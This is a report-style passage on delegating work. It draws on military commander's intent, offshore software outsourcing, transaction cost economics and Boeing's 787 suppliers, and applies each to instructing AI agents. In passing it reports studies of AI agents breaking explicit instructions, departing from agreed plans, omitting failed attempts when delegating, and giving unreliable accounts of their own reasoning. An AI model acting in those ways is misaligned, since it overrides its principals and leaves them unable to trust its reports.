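How worrying the 34% is depends on what a statement of intent is for. Keith Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command*, objects that Shattuck seems to have asked the battalion commanders whether each response matched the one they had in mind. A different response could still serve the commander's purpose. Stewart uses David Alberts and Richard Hayes's distinction between "problem solving" orders, which lead subordinates to a particular solution, and "problem bounding" orders, which set limits and let subordinates find their own. If intent only sets limits, some of the 15 responses that the battalion commanders rejected may have been acceptable.

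On this reading, 34% is the share of episodes in which a subordinate reached the expected decision for the right reasons, and it probably understates how often subordinates acted within the intent. The three decisions that battalion commanders accepted despite the differences arguably count as successes, which raises the figure to 14 of 32, or 44%. Nobody checked how many of the 15 rejected responses also fell within the limits, so the experiment does not give a full count. Some surely did not, since a commander who exposes a company's flank or ignores a threat to the larger operation has failed by either standard.

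The 2019 manual is closer to Stewart's view. It describes intent as setting the boundaries for initiative and does not require commanders who share an understanding of a problem to reach identical solutions. Agency law is similar, since its test is how an agent could reasonably interpret an instruction. Stewart accepts, however, that Shattuck's standard has an advantage, because commanders can coordinate more easily when they can predict one another's decisions. Dayan's brigades evidently could not predict one another's decisions.

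A different test would avoid the problem. Geoffrey Hone and colleagues had proposed it but not yet tried it when Stewart described it in his chapter of *Command Intent*. The senior commander reads the subordinate's orders and judges only whether they use the available forces to best serve the intent.

### Rewriting an instruction for an AI agent

Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, group military command with air traffic control and nuclear power plants, where people also have to adapt plans from distant supervisors who can't anticipate every local condition. Someone who instructs an AI agent is in much the same position as those supervisors, and Tomašev and colleagues include clarity of intent in their definition of intelligent delegation.

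In the early 1990s, Gary Klein, a researcher on decision-making, and his colleagues examined 35 statements of intent from US Army exercises. Klein identified seven components that such a statement might contain, which Stewart lists. All but one of the statements described the desired outcome, but only 8 gave the higher-level purpose of the mission. Klein acknowledged that this may be because the exercise did not represent any division or corps activity above the brigades. More than a third of the statements' content described the plan, which the orders already set out.

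In one of Shattuck's examples, a brigade commander wrote a long statement of intent that told each unit what to do, leaving the unit commanders little room to adapt. When a battalion commander later asked what his mission was, the brigade commander replied, with some frustration, that if the battalion commander didn't get this right, another task force would not be able to get through. Shattuck thought this reply was a clearer statement of intent than the written one.

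An instruction to an AI agent can easily leave out the purpose too. Take this one: "Book the meeting room at the Harbour Hotel for 20 people on November 12." With Klein's components, an invented but realistic version might look like this:

| Klein's component | What the principal writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the mission (higher-level goals) | Two teams have to agree on next year's budget before the board meets on November 16. |
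| Mission objective (image of the desired outcome) | By this Friday we have a confirmed room where 20 people, one of them in a wheelchair, can work together for a full day. |
| Plan sequence | Check that the hotel's room is free, reserve it and send me the confirmation. |
| Rationale for the plan | The hotel is next to the station, and most of the group will come by train. |
| Key decisions | If the hotel is full, choose another venue near the station. Ask me before you change the date. |
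| Anti-goals (outcomes to avoid) | Do not leave us with two bookings to pay for, and do not split the group between rooms. |
| Constraints and considerations | Spend no more than $1,500. Accept only a booking we can cancel free of charge until November 5. Do not tell the venue what the meeting is about. |

Suppose the hotel is full. An agent with only the original instruction has to guess whether the principal would prefer another day, another hotel or no booking at all. The longer version settles this. If the hotel offers the room at half price without refunds, the constraints rule out that offer. If the agent learns from the principal's calendar that the board will now meet on November 10, it can carry out the original instruction anyway, but the purpose gives it a reason to ask whether the booking is still useful.

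Angus Fletcher and Tom Gaines make the same point with a military example in an article for the Modern War Institute. A team is ordered to take a hill so that it can cover a unit below. If another hill gives better cover, the team can take that one instead, and if the unit has moved on, the team doesn't need to take a hill at all. Fletcher and Gaines also warn against competing priorities, such as taking the hill and losing no soldiers. The commander should rank them. In the hotel example, the principal should say whether to give up the location or the price limit if no venue near the station costs less than $1,500.

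Klein found anti-goals less often than any other component, and 76 Australian military personnel rated them the least important. They may deserve more space in instructions to an AI agent. Stewart's chapter describes an experiment by Andrew Leggatt in which more than 100 participants judged whether statements agreed with their commander's intent. Teams closer to the commander in the organisation did better because they were better at recognising false statements. Stewart suggests that orders concentrate on what a commander wants, so recognising what the commander does not want depends on a deeper, unstated understanding. An AI agent that has never worked with the principal is unlikely to have that understanding.

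All this makes it more work to specify a task. The US Army says an intent statement longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, and Klein accepted that a writer could omit components that add little. For a hotel booking, it might be enough to give the purpose, the limits and the date by which the principal needs the room. A principal may also have reasons to withhold the purpose. German commanders in the 19th century shared their intentions sparingly, partly for security, and a principal should likewise be careful about what they tell an AI agent that writes to outsiders.

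### AI agents when the plan changes or fails

A direct test would give some AI agents only a task and others the same task with its purpose, then make the plan fail. Several recent experiments measure related abilities instead.

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) compares language models with people in situations where following a policy to the letter makes little sense. The models kept to the policy when people would have made an exception, much like the company commanders who would not leave their assigned mission. Further training on people's decisions brought the models closer to human judgment, even in scenarios unlike those in the training. OpenAI models needed only 50 examples that included people's explanations. Gemini models improved with 303 examples whether or not these included explanations, so it is unclear how much the reasons contributed. Newer models have since overtaken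 those tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training a model on reasons also differs from giving it a purpose in an instruction.

Users report agents departing from instructions or plans more often than failing to adapt. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, 13.0% of reports involved an agent breaking an explicit instruction, and 11.5% involved an agent departing from the expected course, such as a plan the user had seen. Only 0.5% involved a failure to adapt when circumstances changed. These figures do not show that agents adapt well, because users report what they notice, and poor adaptation may look like a broken instruction. But they are a reason to pair any statement of purpose with firm limits. Otherwise, an agent may treat the purpose as permission to abandon a plan that was working.

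The purpose may change during the work. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user revises a request during a conversation. Across 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations contained more outdated or withdrawn information. The eight models also fully solved fewer tasks when they had to piece together the final request from a changing conversation than when they received it in a single message. In another test, keeping an explicit record of the current requirements solved only part of the problem, raising the average score from 0.367 to 0.467.

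*Use and Disuse* (2026) describes an agent design with a similar record of purposes. Each entry states what the agent is trying to achieve, why, and what would count as success or failure. If an attempt fails, the agent keeps the purpose and adds the recovery beneath it. In the hotel example, the agent would keep looking for a room after finding one hotel full.

Disciplined initiative also requires subordinates to report what has changed, and AI agents can fail at this when they delegate to one another. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compares single agents that search the web with arrangements in which one agent can or must pass the searching to another. When a website refused access, single agents answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% when agents had to delegate and 52% when they could choose. A single agent sees the error, but an agent that delegates receives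 only the other agent's final answer and may never learn that a source was missing. The affected questions may not have been equally difficult in each arrangement, so the gap may have other causes too. Still, a principal can easily ask for a list of failed attempts along with the result.

### Briefing back and rehearsing

An AI agent may know the dictionary meaning of every word in an instruction but not what a particular office means by "urgent" or "final". Shattuck found that some Army officers disagreed about the meaning of standard military terms, even though they shared training, doctrine and experience. The principal can define the few terms on which the work depends, but must first notice that they are ambiguous.

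AI agents also lack the military habit of briefing back, in which subordinates explain their plan to the commander before acting. Users can ask for a plan, and some do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) recommends going further and having language models help users express and confirm what they want before the work starts, while the users are already thinking about the task. A model could draft the rules for the agent, and the user would correct them. One system the paper cites predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy. It got roughly one in seven wrong, which is a good reason for the user to read the draft.

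However, a principal who approves a plan after the subordinate briefs it back learns little about what the subordinate will do once the plan fails. In Shattuck's experiment, the company commanders had all briefed their orders back to their battalion commanders, and almost half of their later responses still failed to match.

Shattuck therefore turned his experiment into a training method. After the commander and the subordinates have written their orders, the unit's executive officer prepares three to five situation reports in which the plan has failed or succeeded unexpectedly but the intent still applies. The commander reasons aloud on video about what each subordinate should do. The subordinates do the same separately, then they all watch the recordings together. The executive officer looks for differences in their reasoning as well as their decisions, since two people can make the same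 decision for different reasons.

A user can do much the same with an AI agent in a few minutes. For the hotel booking, they could write down what the agent should do if the hotel is full, if it offers a cheap rate without refunds, and if the board meeting moves. They would then switch off the agent's tools so that it cannot book anything, give it the instruction and the three situations, and compare its answers with their own. Where the answers differ, Hone's question is useful. If the agent's answer serves the purpose equally well, the instruction needs no change. If several agents must coordinate their work, the user may need the closer match that Shattuck looked for.

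The user should put any corrections into a new version of the instruction and start the real work in a fresh session, because Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that material left over from the rehearsal could affect the outcome. Running the rehearsal on several copies of the agent shows how much its answers vary, but agreement among the copies is weak evidence that they have understood what the user wants. In one scenario of an Australian exercise that Stewart describes, three subordinate commanders largely agreed with one another but not with their superior. Comparing reasoning is also less informative with agents than with people, because an agent's account of its own reasoning can be unreliable.

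Rehearsal can also help a user decide when the agent should stop and ask. The US Army wants subordinates to act when in doubt because contact with headquarters may fail and opportunities may not last. Neither problem usually arises when an agent books a room. A user who can reply within minutes can tell the agent to ask before it spends money or does anything irreversible, and to use its own judgment on the rest. If the agent asks during the rehearsal whether it may phone a second hotel, the user has given it too little freedom.

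## Offshore software projects: what it costs to specify work for someone else

In the 2000s, a large German financial company handed six software projects to vendors in India, where programmers cost much less. Three built new software and three maintained existing systems. In *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India*, Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008) used 27 interviews with people at the company and its vendors to study what each project cost the company on top of its payments to the vendor.

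The extra costs came from four activities. The company's staff had to specify what the software should do, and sometimes design it. They also had to teach the vendor's staff about the company's business and systems (knowledge transfer), check the vendor's work (control), and keep the two teams working together (coordination).

The company had badly underestimated all this. In one project, it expected the vendor to do 60% of the work but ended up doing 70% itself. The manager of another project needed three more people in Germany and put the cost at 600,000 euros. Nobody kept records of the hours, so the researchers rated each project's extra costs from what people said in the interviews. The project managers later agreed with the ratings, which can rank the projects but don't show the differences in euros.

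| Project | Knowledge of the client needed | Contract | Cost of explaining and specifying | Cost of coordinating and checking | Extra costs overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the current-account system | High | Fixed price | High | Low to medium | High |
| New billing system for corporate customers | High | Fixed price | Medium | High | High |
| Maintaining an old payment platform | Medium to high | Fixed price | Medium to high | Medium | Medium to high |
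| Maintaining a customised payment package | Medium to high | Fixed price | Medium to high | Medium | Medium to high |
| New web portal | Low to medium | Fixed price | Medium | Low to medium | Low to medium |
| Maintaining two applications for corporate payments | Medium | Time and materials | Low | Low | Low |

Extra costs were highest where the vendor needed to know most about the company. The current-account system had grown over almost 30 years and contained business rules that the business unit no longer knew about. Its documentation was enormous but still had gaps. The web portal, by contrast, reflected none of the company's own processes, so the vendor could rely mostly on general knowledge of how to build one.

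A client can deal with such a gap by teaching the vendor about the business or by writing a specification so detailed that the vendor doesn't need to understand the business. The second way fails when the client can't put what it knows into writing, which is most likely in the projects that depend on such knowledge. In both of the most expensive projects, the company eventually sent its own staff to India to help.

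The company checked the work so closely because the software often fell short, not because it suspected the vendors of slacking. Its staff described the vendors' programmers as highly motivated, but the programmers often had not understood what the company needed. This is the honest incompetence that Hendry described. The vendors' staffing was more questionable. Many of the programmers came straight from university, and some vendors moved people to other clients once they had learned the job, so the company had to explain everything again.

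Experience with the client helped. In the cheapest project, the vendor's project leader had already worked on another of the company's systems. Dibbern and colleagues also cite a finding by Gopal and others that a vendor's effort, delays and rework varied with its staff's experience and its use of standard processes.

The cheapest project was also the only one in which the client paid for time and materials, meaning the hours worked and the expenses. The other five had a fixed price, and the client was disappointed with the quality of all five. Six projects are too few to establish that the contract made the difference, especially since the cheapest one also had the most experienced vendor staff. A fixed price also limits only what the client pays the vendor. When the vendor struggled with the current-account system, for example, the client's employees took over work that the contract had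 assigned to the vendor.

### Why work takes longer when two sites share it

Some of these costs may come from dividing work between places rather than from hiring an outside company. *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) examined two departments of the telecommunications company Lucent. One had sites in Britain, Germany and India, and the other in the United States and Ireland. Both recorded every change to their software, including who requested it and who worked on it.

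In both departments, a change took roughly two and a half times as long when the people involved worked at more than one site. In the first department, which made 2,227 changes over two years, the average was about five days for one site and 12.7 days for several. In the second, with 4,974 changes, the averages were about seven and 18 days.

Changes involving several sites took longer mainly because they involved more people than similar changes at one site. The data did not support the explanation that these changes were larger. Once Herbsleb and Mockus accounted for a change's size, the number of people involved and a few other factors, distance had no significant effect of its own. They developed this analysis on the first department's data before analysing the second's, where they found the same pattern. They could not rule out that some changes needed more people because they were harder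 in ways the records did not capture.

A survey in the first department suggests how this happens. Employees waited for information or a decision from someone at their own site about as often as from someone at another site, roughly twice a month. But the wait averaged 2.4 days when the person was at another site and 0.9 days when they were local. Employees also found it harder to work out whom to ask at another site. In an earlier case study, Herbsleb and Grinter found that the hardest part of a project split between sites was integrating the parts, largely because informal conversation had broken down.

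Distance between developers does not have to make software worse. In *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) compared parts of Windows Vista that teams developed in one place with parts that teams developed across separate locations, and found a negligible difference in failures after release.

An AI agent usually replies in minutes, so a user rarely has to wait days for an answer, but the user can still cause delays. If the agent needs a decision from someone who is in a meeting, it will wait or guess. Agents also lack the informal conversation that Herbsleb and Grinter found missing between sites. For example, an agent does not overhear colleagues mention at lunch that the requirements have changed.

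### Choosing a contract and a level of detail together

*Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) presents a theory of how much a buyer should specify in advance. Its motivating example is the construction industry, where a buyer pays for a design before building starts. In the model, the buyer chooses how complete to make the design and how to pay the builder.

A more complete design costs more, but it leaves fewer situations in which the plan has to change during construction. More can go wrong in a complex project, so an equally complete design costs more than it would for a simple one.

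Under a fixed-price contract, the builder keeps whatever it saves, so it has a good reason to keep costs down. But if the plan changes, the two sides have to agree on a new price. The builder knows more than the buyer about what the change will cost, and the buyer can't easily switch builders once the work has begun. They may haggle for weeks, or fail to agree on a change that would have benefited both.

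Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer pays the builder's actual costs plus a fee. The builder has little reason to economise, but the buyer can change the plan without renegotiating the whole agreement. In software, a time-and-materials contract works much the same way.

The buyer therefore wants to minimise

D + B + n × f,

where D is the cost of the design, B is the cost of building, n is the expected number of changes and f is the cost of negotiating each one. The work involved in the changes themselves is left out here, on the assumption that it costs the same under either contract. This is a simplified version of the theory, and the numbers that follow are illustrative.

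Suppose building costs $100,000 under a fixed-price contract and $115,000 under a cost-plus one, because the builder is less careful with money under cost-plus. Negotiating each change costs $8,000 under fixed-price and $1,000 under cost-plus. For a simple project, a rough specification costs $2,000 and leaves three changes, while a detailed one costs $8,000 and leaves one. For a complex project, a rough specification costs $5,000 and leaves ten changes, while a detailed one costs $40,000 and leaves five.

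| | Simple project | Complex project |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, rough specification | $126,000 | $185,000 |
| Fixed price, detailed specification | **$116,000** | $180,000 |
| Cost-plus, rough specification | $120,000 | **$130,000** |
| Cost-plus, detailed specification | $124,000 | $160,000 |

The simple project is cheapest with a detailed specification and a fixed price, and the complex project is cheapest with a rough specification and a cost-plus contract. The best level of detail depends on the contract as well as the project. At a fixed price, a detailed specification is better for both projects because each change it prevents saves $8,000, while under cost-plus a rough specification is better for both.

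Extra detail in a specification pays if it costs less than the negotiations it prevents. For the simple project, the detailed specification costs $6,000 more and prevents two changes, so it pays if negotiating a change costs more than $3,000. For the complex project, it costs $35,000 more and prevents five changes, so the threshold is $7,000.

There is some evidence that renegotiation is expensive in practice. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2004) found that the cost of renegotiating highway repair contracts had a significant effect on companies' bids.

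By this reasoning, the German company should have considered paying for time and materials instead of a fixed price in its two most demanding projects. But the theory explains only some of its troubles. The employees who complained about extra costs mostly described explaining, correcting and checking, and they would have had to do much of this under any contract. It may be better to keep a project in-house when it requires so much knowledge of the client. This report discusses that decision in the case of Boeing's 787 suppliers.

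### Cheap corrections and unnoticed mistakes

A user who dislikes an AI agent's first version can ask for another without negotiating a new price or apologising for changing their mind. If the provider charges by use, the arrangement resembles a time-and-materials contract, since the user normally pays for failed attempts too. Both points favour a short first specification, at least for work the user can undo. Many people find it easier to say what is wrong with a draft than to describe the finished product in advance.

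This argument depends on the user noticing what needs to change. In Bajari and Tadelis's building example, somebody usually discovers the flaw in the plan when the pipes run into a beam. An AI agent, however, may fill a gap in its instructions with an assumption and carry on. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), a study of what good specifications for coding agents contain, warns that the resulting code can look as if it answers the request. It also notes that agents struggle to recognise when information is missing, even when asking for it would improve their work. One practitioner's team learned to write "must" instead of "should", because the agent might treat "should" as optional.

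Suppose a rough specification takes 10 minutes to write and leads the agent to make six wrong assumptions, while a detailed one takes an hour and leads to two. If the user notices every mistake and each takes five minutes to correct, the total is 40 minutes for the rough specification and 70 for the detailed one. Now suppose the user misses one mistake in six, and each missed mistake takes three hours to fix later. The expected total rises to 215 minutes for the rough specification but only to about 128 for the detailed one.

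In this example, the detailed specification is worth writing if missing a mistake would be worse than losing 50 minutes. A mistake in software that handles payments is much more likely to be that serious than one in a chart that somebody will look at once.

### Written specifications for coding agents

Programmers have begun to test how much a written specification can guide an AI agent. In specification-driven development, the developer and the agent write a specification, then usually a plan and a list of tasks, before the agent writes any code. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro provide templates for this.

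*The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026), a review of research on how AI affects software specification, distinguishes three ways to use a specification. In the loosest, the specification guides the first version of the code, and the two may later diverge. In a stricter way, developers maintain the specification alongside the code and use tests to keep them consistent. In the strictest, people edit only the specification, and the agent generates the code from it.

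Much of the evidence for spec-driven development comes from companies that sell tools for it. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied how people use it. They analysed Reddit discussions, interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom make such tools, and examined 266 active and popular GitHub projects. They found that details about how to build the software may help the agent but also make the specification go out of date sooner. Interviewees mostly described comparing the specification with the code when they finished a change, and seldom later.

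An outdated specification could do more harm than a short one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, models did worse when a conversation contained requirements the user had since withdrawn. Agents that read an old specification before every task may have the same problem, though Agarwal and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

Students seem to update their specifications even less. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined student software projects and found that only 12% of the specifications changed after work on the corresponding code began. In most projects, the agent wrote the specification as well as the code. Some students gave it detailed instructions for writing the specification, but one prompt read only "you can write the spec". In one project, 13 of the 17 specifications were eight-word placeholders. Professionals may be more careful, but in Spec Kit the agent also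 drafts the specification from a general description, and the developer reviews it.

The German company tried something similar with its billing system, making the vendor responsible for the functional specifications. The company's staff found many gaps when they inspected the specifications at the end of that phase, and the company then took back control of everything except the programming. A specification written by an AI agent can still be useful, because it shows the user some of the agent's assumptions before they turn into code. But this helps only if the user reads it closely, and an assumption the agent left out is as hard to spot there as in the code.

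It is less clear whether the method produces better software. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026), an overview that favours it, claims that specifications refined by people reduced errors by up to 50% in controlled studies. That figure is the best result, not the typical one, and the overview calls this research nascent. A majority of 15 practitioners endorsed each of the 40 practices that the EPIC framework recommends, but their approval does not establish that the practices improve the code. The review of requirements research reports a lack of benchmarks for judging whether software built this way meets its requirements. It also reports that explicit plans can help agents fix problems in code, but poor plans can make them perform worse.

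In the GDPval experiment, GPT-5 did worse after researchers shortened its prompts, which is some evidence that fuller specifications help. But experts who knew the task wrote those prompts. A user who spends an hour writing down requirements they have not thought through may gain very little.

### Practices that carry over from outsourcing

Companies that outsource software have developed ways to limit these costs, and several suit AI agents well. One is the acceptance test, which the client sets in advance and the software must pass before the client accepts it. A coding agent can run such tests itself and correct its work until it passes. This makes a short specification less risky, because failed tests reveal mistakes that might otherwise go unnoticed. However, the tests protect the user only where they check what matters, and if the agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding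 can end up in both. Someone also has to review what the tests leave out. The Fremont car plant case covers how much of this review people can manage.

The German company also tried a pilot task, giving one vendor only the testing of its old payment platform before handing over the maintenance. Extra costs were still fairly high. Testing methods are much the same everywhere, so good testing revealed little about whether the vendor could handle a system full of the company's own processes. A user trying out an AI agent should choose a task, even a small one, that depends on local knowledge. The trial may take only minutes, but the user may have to repeat it if the provider replaces the underlying model, much as the German company had to start again when a vendor's experienced staff moved on.

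Clients also learned to ask for partial results early. One team at the German company waited a long time for a document, then found that the vendor had gone in a completely different direction. Others asked the vendor's staff to explain back what they had learned, because the staff never said when they had not understood. The company's employees attributed this to Indian culture. The researchers, who were German or educated in Germany, acknowledged a risk of cultural bias in their own analysis, and inexperienced staff anywhere may hesitate to admit confusion to a client. With an AI agent, the user can ask for an outline or one finished part first without causing resentment.

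Judging a vendor's work is harder for a company without its own technical staff. In the current-account project, the company built some of the software itself, which the contract did not require, just so that it could judge whether the vendor's solution was right. A company that uses AI agents to write its software also needs people who can judge the work. Such people probably give better instructions too, as the Claude Code data suggested. If the company stops employing programmers because the agents write the code, it may lose the people who can tell when the code is wrong.

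Of the practices used in these offshore projects, having people who bridge both sites has the weakest equivalent in work with AI agents. Vendors usually kept a few employees at the German company's offices, where they could ask questions face to face and pass the answers on to colleagues in India. They learned things that nobody had thought to write down. But in one project the coordinator changed almost every year, and each new one needed passwords, access to systems and a lot of explanation. An AI agent without a record of earlier sessions is in the position of a new coordinator each time it starts. Instruction files stored with the code can preserve some of what it needs, and the case of the laser builders covers what they leave out. For the rest, the agent depends on a user who knows the business and has worked with the agent long enough to anticipate its mistakes.

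## Boeing's 787 suppliers: deciding which work to hand over

Boeing began designing the airliner that became the 787 in January 2003. Boeing gave 65% of the development work to more than 100 suppliers in 12 countries (Zhao, 2016, *Risk Sharing in Joint Product Development*). The largest suppliers designed and built whole sections, such as the wings or the rear of the fuselage (the body of the plane). Boeing specified the parts and how they had to fit together, but left the detailed design to the suppliers. It expected to receive complete sections by June 2007 and join them by the end of July.

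The suppliers paid for their own development work and received nothing until Boeing delivered certified planes, when they would get an agreed price for each one. They kept the intellectual property rights to their work. Boeing hoped that suppliers spending their own money would work hard and keep costs down. It trusted this arrangement enough to let them choose and supervise their own subcontractors.

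The sections for the first plane arrived in May 2007. The rear fuselage's structure was 16% complete, and none of its systems were installed. The nose and forward fuselage had sagged out of shape on the way because the frames and floor beams were unfinished. Because of a parts shortage, temporary fasteners held some of the plane together, and missing records made them hard to replace.

Boeing planned the 787's first flight for August 2007, but the plane first flew on December 15, 2009, 28 months late (Fortune, *The ups and downs of Boeing's 787*, 2009). The first customer, All Nippon Airways, received its plane in September 2011, 40 months late. Zhao puts the cost overrun by then at $11 billion or more, including about $5 billion in penalties to customers. For comparison, Boeing had delivered its previous new airliner, the 777, on time, and Airbus was 20 months late delivering the A380.

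### Outsourcing and the programme's other novelties

Jim Albaugh, Boeing's head of commercial aviation, told students that Boeing had given work to companies that had never done anything like it, then failed to provide the necessary oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *787 Dreamliner teaches Boeing costly lesson on outsourcing*. He thought the recovery had cost far more than keeping key technologies closer to Boeing would have. Boeing still defended its use of suppliers. Reuters' *A wing and a prayer* reports that the company argued in a statement that the suppliers' work and investment had made the plane possible, and that it promised to do more of the next version's design itself.

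The 787 was new in its materials as well as its outsourcing, since no manufacturer had used lightweight composites so extensively in a plane of this size. Christopher Tang, who studies supply chains, told SupplyChainBrain that many suppliers were making their parts for the first time and that Boeing was under severe pressure to finish quickly. Boeing had copied its tiered supplier structure from Toyota, which had spent 50 years refining it.

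Zhao's list of seven major delays helps separate these causes. Parts shortages and unfinished work from suppliers caused most of the first 16 months of announced delay. Another six months followed because Boeing's own workers had installed fasteners wrongly, misled by badly written instructions from Boeing's engineers. Zhao attributes the last three delays to probable technical problems: a structural flaw where the wings join the body, an engine failure and an electrical fire. Strikes accounted for only three of the 40 months of delay.

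Outsourcing played a large part in the 787's problems, but some of the suppliers' unfinished work may reflect the difficulty of the new materials. Spinellis (2026), in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, notes that Boeing admitted to attempting too much outsourcing alongside too many other innovations. Boeing never built an identical plane alone, so the effect of outsourcing is hard to separate from the effects of those other innovations.

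Zhao blames the payment terms rather than "too much outsourcing." He thinks the terms encouraged companies to delay on purpose. As an illustration, suppose two suppliers can each save $30 million by finishing late, for example by training fewer workers. Each late supplier costs the project $50 million, which the two share equally. A late supplier saves $30 million and bears only $25 million of the cost of its own delay, so it comes out ahead by being late, whatever the other supplier does. If both are late, each ends up $20 million worse off than if both had been on time.

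The evidence for deliberate delay is indirect. Zhao notes that Vought, which made the rear fuselage, received the job in November 2003 but waited until May 2006 to build its plant, and used students as inspectors. He finds it hard to believe that experienced companies would do such things by accident. But suppliers that were unable to handle the work could also have done them, and the accounts are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Zhao suggests that partners should share the cost of unavoidable delays and each pay for the delays it could have avoided. He concedes that the two kinds of delay can be hard to tell apart in technically ambitious projects.

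### Why companies make some things and buy others

A team led by Michael Pecht reached a broader diagnosis using transaction cost economics, a theory about when a company should do work itself and when it should buy it from others. The University of Maryland's *Lessons from Boeing's 787 Dreamliner and 737 MAX* (2026) summarises the team's finding that outsourcing safety-critical parts made coordination more complex, gave suppliers room for opportunism and weakened Boeing's oversight.

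The theory began when Ronald Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why companies exist if markets can coordinate production through prices. He answered that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find out prices, negotiate and write contracts. An employer avoids much of this by giving instructions. But managing work gets harder as a company takes on more of it, so a company should grow until organising one more piece of work internally would cost as much as buying it.

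Transaction costs are the costs of finding, negotiating with, adapting to and policing whoever does the work. In *Transaction-Cost Economics* (1979), Oliver Williamson set out three features of a transaction that affect them:

- **Investment specific to the relationship.** A plant designed for the 787's rear fuselage is worth much less for any other purpose.
- **Uncertainty.** The less the parties can foresee, the more often they must adapt their agreement. New materials made this likely for the 787.
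- **Frequency.** Building a factory or training a team makes more sense for a section that the company will need hundreds of times than for a single prototype.

Specific investment matters because of opportunism, which Williamson defined as "self-interest seeking with guile". Before the contract, a buyer may be able to choose among several suppliers. Once a supplier has built a special plant and the buyer has designed its product around it, neither can easily leave. Either party can then threaten to withhold cooperation unless it gets better terms, which economists call hold-up. A company that expects a hold-up may refuse to invest, even if both sides would have gained.

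Boeing may have encountered a mild form of this with its fasteners. Alcoa, the supplier, said that limited capacity meant it would need 60 weeks to deliver them. Zhao believes that Alcoa was bargaining for a better deal and that Boeing prolonged the wait by pressing for a lower price. Boeing later brought some of the 787 work in-house. In 2009 it announced that it was buying Vought's plant in South Carolina. Design News' *What's Causing Huge Delays for the Boeing 787 Dreamliner?* (2009) describes the purchase as an effort to regain control of the supply chain.

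Masten (1984), in *The Organization of Production*, tested the theory on components for a large aerospace contractor. He estimated that the probability of the contractor making a component itself was about 92% if the component was complex and specially designed for the contractor, about 31% if it was specially designed but simple, and only about 2% if it was complex but other companies could use it too. Complexity therefore made little difference unless the component was also specially designed.

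By this pattern, the 787's main sections were the kind of work a manufacturer would nearly always keep. But Masten's results describe what a contractor chose and do not establish that the choice saved money. Boeing also had reasons to outsource that have little to do with transaction costs, since its suppliers contributed capital and giving work to their countries helped it sell planes there. Boeing's *15 years on, the 787 Dreamliner continues to lead* (2026) calls the plane the bestselling passenger widebody in history, so the badly managed handover did not prevent it from selling well.

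### Buying a result or the right to give instructions

Coase treated employment as an alternative to buying, and Herbert Simon explained the difference in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951). Under a sales contract, the seller promises something specific at an agreed price. An employee accepts a wage and lets the employer decide later, within limits, what the work will be. The zone of acceptance is the range of instructions the employee will follow without asking for new terms.

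Suppose a shop owner will need either the stock counted or the windows painted next week, with equal probability. The right job is worth $500 to the owner and the wrong one $200. A worker is willing to count the stock for $250 or paint for $270. If the owner orders a stock count now, the expected gain is $350 − $250 = $100. Employing the worker for $270 and choosing the job next week raises the gain to $230. If the owner already knew that the stock needed counting, ordering that job outright would be better, with a gain of $250. Employment is worth more when the employer cannot predict which job will be needed and the worker has little preference between them.

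In daily use, an AI agent resembles the employee. A user can give it one task in the morning and a different one in the afternoon without agreeing new terms. The user doesn't have to compensate it for preferring counting to painting, so there is no extra $20 to pay. Legally, though, the user is buying a service from the provider.

The provider also sets the limits of what the AI agent will do, through training and system instructions, and can change them without asking the user. Tomašev and colleagues use the related term "zone of indifference" for instructions that an agent carries out without critical thought. They worry that this zone is too wide in current AI systems, which comply with almost anything that does not trigger a safety rule. A misunderstood request may pass from one AI agent to a second and then a third without any of them questioning it. The wide zone makes the AI agent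 flexible but removes a check that employers get from their staff. An employee might object to an absurd instruction, while Spinellis warns that an AI agent often will not.

### Hold-up by providers and platforms

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents will lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. An AI agent can request many quotes at once and keep negotiating for months, since its time costs little. If using markets becomes cheaper, companies should buy more and make less. But Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that AI agents may also make coordinating work inside a company cheaper, which would favour larger companies. We cannot predict from Coase's reasoning which effect will be stronger, because that depends on which costs fall further.

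The user and the AI agent have almost nothing to haggle over, because the agent isn't paid. The bargaining problem arises instead with the companies the arrangement depends on.

One of these is the provider. A company that uses an AI agent seriously will write instructions, build tests and connect the agent to its systems, and some of this work is useless with another provider's model. Suppose that switching to an equally good rival at the same price would cost $40,000. The current provider can then charge up to $40,000 more in total before the company would save money by leaving. If the company cuts the switching cost to $10,000 by keeping its instructions and tests in a form that works with several models, the provider can charge only up to $10,000 more.

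Price changes are the easiest to notice. Spinellis also lists silent changes in a model's behaviour, its availability and the provider's data policies. A provider that sells to many customers on standard terms may struggle to charge one of them more, but a change that suits most customers can still break one company's work. The company can detect such a change by regularly rerunning a fixed set of tasks, though this helps less if it has no other provider ready.

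The other source of hold-up is the platform the AI agent acts on, such as an online shop or a messaging service. Suppose a restaurant spends $6,000 setting up an AI agent to order supplies through its account on an online marketplace, and the agent will save it $10,000. After the restaurant has spent the money, the marketplace threatens to block the agent, and the restaurant agrees to give up half the saving. The restaurant keeps $5,000, which is less than it spent. If it foresees this, it will not set up the agent, and a net gain of $4,000 is lost.

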